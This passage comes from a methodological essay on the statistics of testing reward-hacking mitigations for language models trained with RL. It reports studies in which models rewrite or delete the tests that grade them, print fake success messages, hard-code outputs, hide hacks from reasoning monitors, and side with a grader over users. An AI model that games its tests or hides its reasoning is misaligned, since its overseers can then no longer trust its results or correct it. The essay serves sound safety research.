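| Problems solved on all tests | 1.2% | 28.5% | 0.0002 (t-test) |

The t-tests assume roughly normal scores, but these are far from normal. A rank test, which doesn't need that assumption, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for problems solved on all tests but 0.09 for visible passes with hidden failures. Collapsed runs have no visible passes, so the second measure ranks them as having the least reward hacking. Two of the three collapsed runs are in the arm without the penalty.

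Two borderline runs also affect the p-values. With the penalty, seed 5 counts as hacking because its two pass rates differ by 20 problems, just over the limit of 18 (30 points). With a limit of 35 points, only one penalized run would have counted as hacking, and the p-value would have been 0.020 instead of 0.070. Without the penalty, the one "honest" run passed the visible test on five problems but failed a hidden test on each. Counting it as collapsed lowers the p-value for honest runs from 0.020 to 0.003.

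The penalty very probably worked in this setting. The share of problems solved was 27 percentage points higher for models trained with it (95% t-interval about 17 to 38), and this measure doesn't depend on a cutoff between honest and hacking runs. But a team should name its main measure, and any cutoff that measure uses, before training starts. Otherwise, it will have to correct for four comparisons.

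Counting the runs that hacked also wastes information, because it reduces each run to a yes or a no. If the true hacking rate were 70% without the penalty and 20% with it, Fisher's test on ten runs per arm would be significant only about 43% of the time, and 80% power would require about 18 runs per arm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten seeds per setting. Without a monitor, all the runs hacked on hard problems and 60% did on an easier set, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09 for this difference.

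### When and how to test for hacking

The result also depends on when researchers measure the hack rate. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The models tried to do so from the start but failed, because their own solutions could not pass the tests they wrote. After about ten training steps they mostly returned to honest attempts. From about step 25 they learned to replace the tests with a line that prints a success message. This happened with all five seeds for both models. A measurement at step 20 would have missed the later hacking, and a mitigation that only slowed learning would have looked effective in an experiment that ended there.

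In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with penalties from two different detectors. With a fairly weak penalty and 16 runs per arm, hacks made up 30% of passes with the HACKTRACE detector and 39% with the other, averaged over evaluations from step 20 to step 120. At step 120 alone, they made up 7% and 33%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is −36 to +18 points, which shows that even 16 runs per arm give a very imprecise comparison when some runs hack nearly always and others hardly ever.

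Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs to step 360 with a penalty ten times as strong. By then the models in both arms had stopped hacking, so comparing hack rates would have shown no difference. But models trained with the HACKTRACE penalty passed honestly on 22% of the problems, while those trained with the weaker detector passed honestly on only 2%, because 90% of their responses contained no code. This was probably because the weaker detector also penalized honest solutions substantially, which made writing no code the safest choice. After the weaker detector was retrained on better labels, models trained with it still passed honestly on 26% of the problems late in training.

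The prompt and the sampling settings can change a hack rate as much as some mitigations do. Jiang and colleagues' usual prompts told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. When the model could not edit the tests, the prompt also said that it could hard-code the expected outputs. Removing this permission lowered the share of responses with a shortcut from 22% to 0.9%. When the model could edit the tests, removing the words "by any means necessary" did not lower the share, which went from 16.3% to 19.5%. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked 96% of the time with greedy decoding and 85% of the time at a temperature of 1. The baseline and the mitigated model therefore need the same prompt and sampling settings, and claims about ordinary use need to be tested with prompts typical of that use.

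### What the mitigation experiments found

Khalifa and colleagues designed a task whose true result they could check exactly. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or rewriting the test. A separate check that the model cannot alter shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

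They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After RL, the model hacked more than 96% of the time. They then tried several mitigations:

| Mitigation | Hack rate | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
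| Lower reward for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Inoculation prompting (described below) | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |
| No cheating in the worked examples | Near zero | About 78% |

Judged by hack rate alone, all five interventions succeeded, including the strict instruction that left the model unable to solve anything. On other tasks, increasing the penalty also reduced the share of passes that were hacks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

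The paper doesn't report uncertainty intervals or the number of training runs for these comparisons, so the collapse after the strict instruction is hard to interpret. Three of the 20 runs in Jiang and colleagues' Python experiment also collapsed, two of them without any penalty, so a single collapse could be due to chance. The advantage of removing the cheating examples is easier to believe, because this removed the behavior before RL could amplify it, but it also needs repeated runs.

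Wu and Tang lowered the reward of responses whose internal states resembled those of a model taking a shortcut. They measured the hack rate while the model could rewrite the tests and pass@1 while it could not, so hacks could not inflate pass@1. All figures are percentages, and those on the left of each arrow are from training without a mitigation:

| Model | Hack rate | Pass@1 on LeetCode | Pass@1 after training without the loophole |
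|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 → 24.9 | 1.2 → 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 78.9 → 15.1 | 1.9 → 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.0 → 18.1 | 11.5 → 20.1 | not given |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.2 → 16.0 | 14.0 → 24.5 | not given |

These are also single figures, reported without intervals or the number of runs. Jiang and colleagues' ten unpenalized runs show that falls of 59 to 75 points are not large enough on their own to rule out chance. Seven of those ten runs hacked. If 70% of unpenalized runs hack, then in two such runs the first will hack and the second will not 21% of the time. Among the ten runs, every pair of a hacking and a non-hacking run differs by at least 80 points.

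Wu and Tang's result is more convincing because it appeared in four models. If each had a 21% chance of such a fall without any real effect, all four would show one about 0.2% of the time. The smaller differences are much less secure. When another language model judged the responses and triggered the penalty, the hack rates were 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama, which is 7 to 9 points higher than with Wu and Tang's own method. Run noise could easily explain that gap.

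In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to hack to every training prompt and removed it afterwards, aiming for the model to learn to hack on request rather than in general. They tested this with supervised fine-tuning on solutions that cheated, not with RL. Averaged over five training runs, the method lowered the hack rate and raised the share of correct solutions. The paper reports standard errors across these runs.

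Results also vary with the wording of the instruction. In an experiment on sycophancy, where a model learns to agree with users who are wrong, Wichers and colleagues changed "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct", and the method became much less effective. Five runs with one instruction therefore give good evidence about that instruction but only limited evidence about the method in general.

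Results with RL also depend on how specific the instruction is. In the *Countdown* task, Khalifa and colleagues used an instruction that described exactly how to rewrite the test. Models hacked nearly every time with the instruction and almost never after it was removed. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports an experiment with GRPO on Llama 3.3 70B in which a similarly specific instruction left almost no hacking at test time, while the best general instruction to hack left a rate of about 50%. Developers who don't yet know which hack a model will find can only use a general instruction, so the 50% figure is more relevant to them.

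Jiang and colleagues' main experiments offer the best evidence on variation between runs, with 8 to 16 runs for each penalty. Strong HACKTRACE penalties lowered the share of passes that were hacks from 82–91% to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for changes this large across so many runs, but all the runs used one model and one kind of task.

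### How detector errors distort the comparison

Outside such specially designed tasks, researchers usually rely on a detector, such as a classifier or another language model, to identify hacks. Its recall $r$ is the share of hacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of honest responses that it flags. If the true hack rate is $h$, the observed rate is $rh + f(1-h)$. Solving for $h$ gives

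$$h = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{r - f}$$

For a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, an observed rate of 11.7% means a true rate of (11.7 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 10%. This is what the same detector would show in four experiments:

| True hack rate | Observed rate | True reduction | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 25% | 46.5% → 24.8% | 50% | 47% |
| 10% → 5% | 11.7% → 7.4% | 50% | 37% |
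| 1% → 0.5% | 3.9% → 3.4% | 50% | 11% |
| 10% → 10%, but recall falls to 50% | 11.7% → 7.7% | none | 34% |

If the detector works equally well in both arms, its errors make a mitigation look weaker than it is. This bias is small for common hacks and severe for rare ones, because at a true rate of 1% most flagged responses are false positives. The formula corrects the bias but doesn't restore the lost precision. It also divides the standard error by $r - f$, and it can give a negative rate if the observed rate is below $f$.

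A mitigation that lowers the detector's recall looks more effective than it is. In the last row, the model hacks as often as before, but the observed rate falls by a third. Applying the formula with the old recall increases the error. It gives a corrected rate of 5.4%, which would mean that the mitigation nearly halved the hacking. The correction is valid only if researchers estimate recall and the false positive rate separately in each arm.

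A detector's recall can change because the model starts to hack in a different way. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, one version of the HACKTRACE detector found every hack among passing solutions that hard-coded or special-cased the expected outputs. On problems where hacks mostly involved editing the tests, it found 71%. If a mitigation shifted all of a model's hacks from hard-coding to editing tests, the measured rate would fall from 10.9% to 8.0% even if the true rate stayed at 10%. Detectors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar problem. Wong and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that penalizing the hacks such a detector finds can make the reasoning less open without stopping the hacks.

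The best check is to have people examine a random sample of responses from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. The sample has to include responses that the detector did not flag, since only those can reveal missed hacks. Jiang and colleagues first used a labeling procedure that skipped many failed attempts and counted them as honest. When they examined 1,000 of these, drawn at random from the problems with editable tests, they found 104 shortcuts, nearly all attempts to empty the test file. More complete labeling raised the measured rate on the test problems from 10.6% to 16.3%, a larger change than some mitigations produce.

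Such samples need enough actual hacks to give a useful estimate of recall. The model took only 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts when it had the neutral prompt and tests it could not edit. The detector found 27 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 57% to 85% for its recall. Since the corrected rate is roughly the observed rate divided by recall, this uncertainty alone can change the result by a factor of 1.5.

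Overall agreement between a detector and people is less informative than the detector's recall and false positives. Khalifa and colleagues report that their language-model judge had 75% agreement with human annotators for one model, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.68. With only two labels, 75% agreement cannot give a kappa above 0.53, so the annotators presumably used more than two categories. These figures don't show how many hacks the judge missed.

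### How many tests rare hacks require

As mitigations improve, researchers have to compare hacking rates close to zero. Suppose one model hacks in 3.1% of test scenarios, a second in 3.3%, and an older one in 39%.

The number of scenarios needed follows from the same reasoning as the number of training runs, except that a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. For 80% power, each model needs

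$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing rates of 3.1% and 3.3% requires $7.84 \times 0.062 / 0.002^2$, or about 120,000, independent scenarios per model. With 1,000 scenarios each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to +1.7 points, which is compatible with either model being clearly better. By contrast, about 20 scenarios per model are enough to distinguish 3.1% from 39%.

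A paired comparison, which tests both models on the same scenarios, can require fewer scenarios. If about half of each model's failures were on scenarios where the other also failed, the number required would fall to roughly 63,000. Near-duplicate scenarios increase the number required.

Even a mitigation that halves the hack rate is hard to confirm when hacks are rare:

| Hack rate | Responses needed per arm |
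|---|---|
| 10% → 5% | about 430 |
| 1% → 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | about 47,000 |

A team that finds no hacks can still calculate an upper limit on the hack rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent responses is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. More generally, zero hacks in $n$ independent responses rule out rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Zero hacks in 300 responses are therefore compatible with a rate just below 1%, which would produce nearly 10,000 hacks in a million deployment responses.

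For a claim about a training recipe, the confidence interval is calculated over training runs, and there are usually far fewer of these. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which trained small agents with 50 seeds, reports a Wilson interval of 0% to 7.1% for an outcome that occurred in none of its 50 runs. If no hacking occurs in ten runs, the upper limit is 28%, and with five runs it is 43%.

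## How strong the evidence for a mitigation should be

In the Python experiment by Jiang and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in seven of ten training runs without the penalty and two of ten with it (p = 0.070). A team with only this result could wait for a significant one, adopt the penalty because it has few drawbacks, or weigh the possible losses from adopting it against those from leaving it out. All three policies have defenders, though few of them write about reward hacking.

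### Waiting for significance

The argument for the conventional standard goes like this:

1. Training runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the gains that papers report.
2. Other teams build on published claims, and few of them repeat the experiment first.
3. A threshold fixed in advance stops researchers from picking whichever standard their result happens to meet.
4. Nobody should therefore accept a mitigation until enough runs show a significant effect.

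Verma comes close to this position, listing a 2-point RL gain among the claims that a single seed cannot support. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe accuracy differences between single runs at their scale as noise. Neither source sets a standard for mitigations, so the step to mitigations is a reconstruction. Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa, an older language model, had a standard deviation of 14 points on one dataset.

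A calculation from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, adds to the case. If $R$ is the ratio of effective to ineffective methods among those tested, and $\alpha$ is the chance that an ineffective method appears to succeed, then

$$\text{share of successes that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

Suppose researchers test 100 methods, of which 20 work, with 20% power and a 5% rate of false successes. They will find four of the 20 effective methods, and four of the 80 ineffective ones will also appear to succeed. Half of the reported successes are then false. Changing the assumptions gives:

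| Situation | True successes | False successes | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% power | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 80% power | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 20% power, and bias turns a tenth of the failures into successes | 5.6 | 11.6 | 33% |
| 20% power, five teams test each method, and one success is enough | 13.4 | 18.1 | 43% |
| 20% power, and a second test of the same size must also succeed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

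*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the share of findings that are true, and the last row shows the same effect. But with such low power, requiring two successes also discards 19 of the 20 effective methods.

The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and the model has critics. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that the model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007), in the *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answers that the equations work for any threshold. Both have a point. Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the share of true successes in the first row to about three quarters, so a very low p-value from a small experiment is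 much stronger evidence than a borderline one. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* questions the model's division of methods into those that work and those that don't. Most changes to training probably have some effect, so "works" has to mean having an effect large enough to be useful.

The best objection to the conventional standard is that it doesn't account for how much harm errors do. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, points out that medical trials usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect, and that the theory of hypothesis testing does not justify this imbalance. The test is also the same whether missing a real effect would lead to one death or a thousand.

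Defenders of a threshold can reply that it applies to what gets published as established, not to immediate practical decisions, and that some replication is better than none when the full standard is too expensive. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, discovered how unreliable their comparisons were by doing one additional training run.

### Adopting cheap mitigations early

A team might instead argue that missing a useful mitigation is worse than using a useless one for a while, because its mitigation requires few resources and is easy to remove, and undetected reward hacking could do serious damage. If so, the team should accept weaker evidence than usual. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it draws on medicine and safety testing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that someone who considers misses the worse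 error would choose higher power than the usual 80%.

Manski's example is a Chinese trial of two antiviral drugs early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Of 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 who did not. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a death rate 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to one 5.7 points higher, and the trial report concluded that the drugs had shown no benefit. Manski argues that the result was suggestive evidence in their favor, and that with no good standard treatment available, there was little reason to put the burden of proof on the new treatment.

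The drugs later failed to save lives in the much larger British RECOVERY trial. The original conclusion was still unjustified, because an interval that wide could not have shown that the drugs were useless. But the later result is a reminder that people who routinely act on weak evidence will often adopt things that don't work.

For reward hacking, the more serious objection is that a mitigation that looks easy to adopt may have hidden drawbacks. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a strict instruction not to tamper took almost no effort to add, but the model stopped solving puzzles. Developers also often lack both a measure of true performance and labels showing which responses are hacks, and Khalifa and colleagues note that all their mitigations need some access to one or the other during training.

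The argument holds if the team includes these costs and keeps measuring real performance after adopting the mitigation, but only for mitigations that have low total costs and are easy to reverse. It doesn't cover a penalty built into a multimillion-dollar training run, which is expensive and hard to reverse.

### Weighing expected losses

Both policies are special cases of a more general one. Let $q$ be the probability that a mitigation works, $B$ the loss it prevents if it does, and $C$ its cost, which the team pays either way. Using it is worthwhile if

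$$qB > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{C}{B}$$

The position has three premises. A decision should depend on the size of the possible losses as well as their probability. Evidence should change the probabilities gradually, not all at once at a threshold. Updating also requires starting probabilities, so the team should state its prior. Statisticians have defended versions of this view since Abraham Wald's work in 1939. Manski follows Wald but recommends Bayesian decisions only when the prior is credible.

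Take a mitigation that would prevent a loss of 10 units and has a one-in-five chance of working before any tests. The tests in the second and third rows have 20% power and a 5% rate of false successes:

| Evidence | Chance that it works | Expected gain if it costs 1 | Expected gain if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| One non-significant test | 17% | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| One significant test | 50% | +4.0 | +1.0 |
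| Hacking in 2 of 10 runs, down from 7 of 10 | 73% | +6.3 | +3.3 |

If the cost is 1, the team should use the mitigation regardless of what a single small test finds. If the cost is 4, the team needs evidence first, but a p-value of 0.070 is enough.

The 73% also assumes that, if the penalty works, every pair of hack rates in which it helps is equally likely. If the team instead starts with independent uniform priors for the two hack rates, the probability that the penalty lowers the rate is 98.5%. Despite this large difference, both priors lead to the same decision here, though they would lead to different decisions if the mitigation cost 8.

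When nobody can defend a prior, Manski recommends minimizing the maximum regret, which is the largest average loss that a decision rule could cause compared with always making the right choice. If one option is better by some amount, the regret is that amount times the probability that the rule chooses the other. In trials, choosing the option with the better average result is a good approximation to the rule that minimizes maximum regret.

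Choosing a sample size to limit regret can require far less data than a significance test. Manski describes a melanoma trial of 1,939 patients in which the investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.85 points (0.17 × 5). Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low, counting side effects as well as survival.

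Suppose the scores of RL training runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a team trains three models with each of two recipes. If it picks the recipe with the better average, its regret (the average number of points it loses by sometimes choosing the worse recipe) is at most 0.28 points. If it keeps the old recipe unless the new one is significantly better, its regret can reach 1.7 points. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take 16 runs per recipe.

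One objection to a Bayesian analysis is that a team can get any answer it wants by choosing its prior and its losses. A company that wants to release a model soon may well underestimate the damage from reward hacking. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate.

The best protection is to state the prior and the losses before the experiment and to report the break-even probability $C/B$, so that readers can substitute their own figures. A 5% threshold also involves a value judgment, but it is unstated and the same in every case.

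### Using a mitigation is not the same as controlling a risk

Expected loss is the best of these guides for deciding whether to use a mitigation, but it does not justify claiming that reward hacking is under control. Philosophers use "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that people can choose a policy sensibly without accepting any one of the hypotheses that fit the data.

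In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the penalty would be worth using under most plausible assumptions. But two of the ten penalized runs still hacked, and the Wilson interval for the share of penalized runs that hack is 6% to 51%.

Falsely claiming that a mitigation works can do more harm than the useless mitigation itself. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its responses and a separate monitor catches 90% of those hacks, leaving 1% of responses as undetected hacks. A team that adopts a useless mitigation and keeps the monitor wastes some money, but if it believes the mitigation works and turns off the monitor, undetected hacks rise to 10% of responses.

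Even a perfect record in a small experiment leaves a lot of room for hacking. If 30% of all training runs would hack, the chance of seeing none in ten independent runs is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. The exact two-sided 95% upper limit comes from

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 31\%$$

This is close to the Wilson limit of 28%. To bring a one-sided limit down to 5%, a team needs 59 runs without hacking.

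After ten runs without hacking, a uniform prior gives a one in 12 probability that the next run will hack. That figure is reasonable for deciding whether to do another run, but showing that the risk is under control requires ruling out high hacking rates, and ten clean runs can't rule out a rate of 30%.

### Why "no significant loss of performance" is not enough

Papers on mitigations often say that the method preserved the model's abilities because the difference in test scores was not significant, but a small enough experiment will almost always give that result.

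Wu and Tang also trained models without the loophole to see whether their mitigations did any harm. Because the differences were within sampling variance, they conclude that coding ability stayed intact. With one version of their penalty, Phi-4-mini's score fell from 15.2% to 12.7% on LeetCode, a loss of about a sixth of its correct solutions, and from 68.2% to 65.2% on HumanEval's 164 problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error on HumanEval is about 3.7 points, so the 90% interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 3, without counting run-to-run noise. The version that reduced hacking most lost only 0.4 points, but its interval still includes a loss of 6 points.

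To show that performance was preserved, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin $M$, the largest loss they would accept. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change in performance, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, and claim non-inferiority only if the lower end is above $-M$. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below $+M$. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for a mitigation because an improvement in performance is acceptable.

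With a margin of 2 points, significance and non-inferiority can occur in any combination:

| Measured change | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.0 | −4.3 to +2.3 | No | No |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.5 to +1.1 | No | Yes |
| −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 | 0.8 | −4.3 to −1.7 | Yes | No |

The situation in the first row is common. *Persuasion Index* compared two versions of its method and found a difference of 1.7 points. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), but an equivalence test also failed (p = 0.095). The experiment was too small to tell whether the two versions perform differently.

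If the true loss is zero and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, 80% power for non-inferiority requires

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{M}\right)^2$$

runs per arm. For a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points and a margin of 2, that is seven runs if $\sigma$ is known. If the mitigation really costs 1 point, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the number rises to 28.

The margin should reflect how large a performance loss the reduction in hacking justifies. It also has to account for losses adding up, since five successive mitigations could each pass with a 2-point margin and together lower performance by almost 10 points.

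Passing an equivalence test establishes equivalence only under the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the share of answers that were not self-interested differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. This result passes the test with a 5-point margin. With reasoning turned off, the same model trained on harmful advice scored 30 points lower than the copy.

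### When there is only one large training run

Few laboratories can repeat a frontier-scale training run, so most have to learn what they can from one. Verma defends single-seed results when measurements within the run vary little. In Verma's example, a result on EAGLE-3, a method for faster text generation, was uncertain by only about 2 points, based on its spread across prompts and its stability across settings. These measurements describe only one trained system, so Verma does not extend this defense to gains from RL or claims of stability.

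*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example of what several checkpoints can add. It studied four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training to see whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

To test whose preference a model follows, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership another, a second copy learned the reverse, and they compared how the two behaved. They trained 36 copies per checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both ways of assigning the styles to each pair.

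Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Results for pairs that did not involve the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any authority. In an honesty test, the late checkpoint broke a promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%.

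Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so the growth of that gap from 16 to 78 points is far too large to be noise from sampling answers. The checkpoints are good evidence that this model changed during this run. They are much weaker evidence that RL generally has this effect, because all four come from the same run. A trait that drifted up or down at random between checkpoints would rise three times in a row in one run out of eight. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that using a single run is a limitation.

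They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Because these are separate training runs, they add independent evidence, but for the different claim that rewarding hacks makes a model more sensitive to its grader.

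Smaller replications can use many seeds and test whether an effect exists, but they can't establish its size in a larger model, or even that it will occur there. When Wu and Tang gave their two models easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, went back to hacking. So a mitigation might look unnecessary or essential depending on how hard the tasks are for the model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* used 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, which is one reason its clean runs are hard to interpret.

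A laboratory can also branch a large run, by continuing several copies of one checkpoint with the mitigation and several without. This is a proper experiment on what the mitigation does from that point onward, and it costs much less than repeating the whole run. It can't show how the effect varies between starting points. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between checkpoints from separate runs, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between branches of one checkpoint, then with $T$ starting checkpoints and $m$ branches per arm from each, the standard error is

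$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/m}{T}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5 points and $\sigma_w$ is 4. With 16 branches per arm from a single checkpoint, the standard error is 5.2 points, but counting only the variation among branches would give 1.4. Spreading the same 16 branches over four separate runs lowers the standard error from 5.2 to 2.9 points.

Successive models are separate runs, but a lower hack rate in a new model is weak evidence for any one mitigation, because the data, the model's size and often the tests have changed too. The evidence is much better if the laboratory branches each new model's training into one run with the mitigation and one without. If the mitigation had no effect, all five of five models would show an improvement only one time in 32, and because the models differ, the result would also be more general.

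### Rules for judging a small reported improvement

For a reported gain of a few points, or a similarly modest fall in a hack rate, these are reasonable conclusions:

| Evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| One run per arm, with error bars for answers or questions only | The method is a candidate for retesting |
| One run per arm, but a gain of at least 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs in closely similar experiments | The method probably helped, if that standard deviation applies here |
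| Three to five runs per arm, and a t-interval that excludes zero | The method probably helps on this model and test, by somewhat less than reported |
| The same result on new questions and another model family, or from another group | Others can build on the method for similar tasks |
| A replicated fall in hacking, and real performance within a margin fixed beforehand | The mitigation works at an acceptable cost |
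| An upper limit on hacking below the tolerable rate, over enough runs and under realistic conditions, with missed hacks checked | The risk is under control in those conditions |

A result counts as at least one row weaker if the researchers chose it as the best of several, or if the baseline scored below independent measurements of the same model. A team can reasonably start using a mitigation on first-row evidence if it needs few resources and can be reversed, but the team should keep its other safeguards until the evidence reaches the last row.

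## What a trustworthy report contains

Readers can judge a small gain only if the paper reports how many models the researchers trained, how many variations they tried and what the error bars measure. Existing guidelines cover some of this, but they conflict in places, and the newest conference rules cover training runs in less detail than some older ones did.

### Existing guidelines and where they conflict

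Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error calculated over those questions, and paired differences between models.

A table can correctly print very different numbers after the "±" for the same score, depending on which recommendation it follows. R1-Distill's ten evaluations on AIME 2024 averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error of that average is 1.5 points as an estimate of accuracy on these 30 questions, and about 7 points as an estimate of accuracy on questions of this kind.

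The two papers also differ on how large a test should be. Hochlehnert and colleagues run 30-question tests repeatedly, while Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Miller's advice is better for claims about general mathematical ability, because scores also vary with which questions a test includes.

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise choosing the temperature that gives each model its best accuracy, and Miller warns against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Miller's example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise from sampling answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over more answers can't reduce that variance. A team can follow both recommendations by tuning the temperature for accuracy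 on separate questions and then keeping it fixed.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also want everyone to use the same evaluation software, and they published theirs so that anyone can run it on rented hardware. Shared software makes scores comparable, but it also gives everyone the same bugs. A second program is still worth using as a check, as when Limozin and colleagues confirmed the DeepSpeed problem by training in separate software.

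Neither paper asks for repeated training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues' inventory of evaluation settings covers ten RL-trained models, whose developers sampled between one and 64 answers per AIME question. For four of the ten, they sampled five or fewer. The inventory doesn't list training seeds, so it can't show how often RL papers repeat their training.

Conferences could require this information. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a checklist on which authors in 2026 must say whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. These details would clear up the confusion over R1-Distill. But authors may answer "No" on the checklist because error bars would take too much computing, and papers are generally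 not rejected for that answer.

NeurIPS prefers that authors report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval if they haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed. Even if the errors are normal, a bar of two standard errors on either side of the average of three training runs contains the true mean only about 82% of the time.

ICLR, another leading conference, recommends but doesn't require a paragraph on reproducibility for its 2027 meeting. The paragraph was also optional in 2026. Two older checklists, one from McGill University and the other ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 language-processing conference, include the exact number of training and evaluation runs among the details to report.

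| Guideline | Error bars | Number of training runs | What else the team tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Standard deviation over evaluation seeds | No | No |
| Miller | Standard error over questions | No | No |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Yes, or a reason for leaving them out | No | Whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments |
| ICLR 2027 | No | No | No |
| McGill University | Yes | Yes | Range of settings and how the team chose among them |
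| ACL 2021 | Yes, or other summary statistics | Yes | Range of settings and how the team chose among them |

Adding statistical requirements does not necessarily improve reports. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the growth of these requirements at NeurIPS. The 2021 checklist had a single question, about error bars, with repeated runs under different random seeds as its example. Recht considers that question reasonable because it is useful to know whether a randomized method gives stable results. For RL, the old example was more useful than the newer wording about significance, because a list of every run's score gives readers more information than a p-value.

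NeurIPS has also made failed replications easier to publish, which should reduce the winner's curse. In 2026 it accepts ["Negative Results"] as a type of contribution, and it has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track.

### Null runs and positive controls

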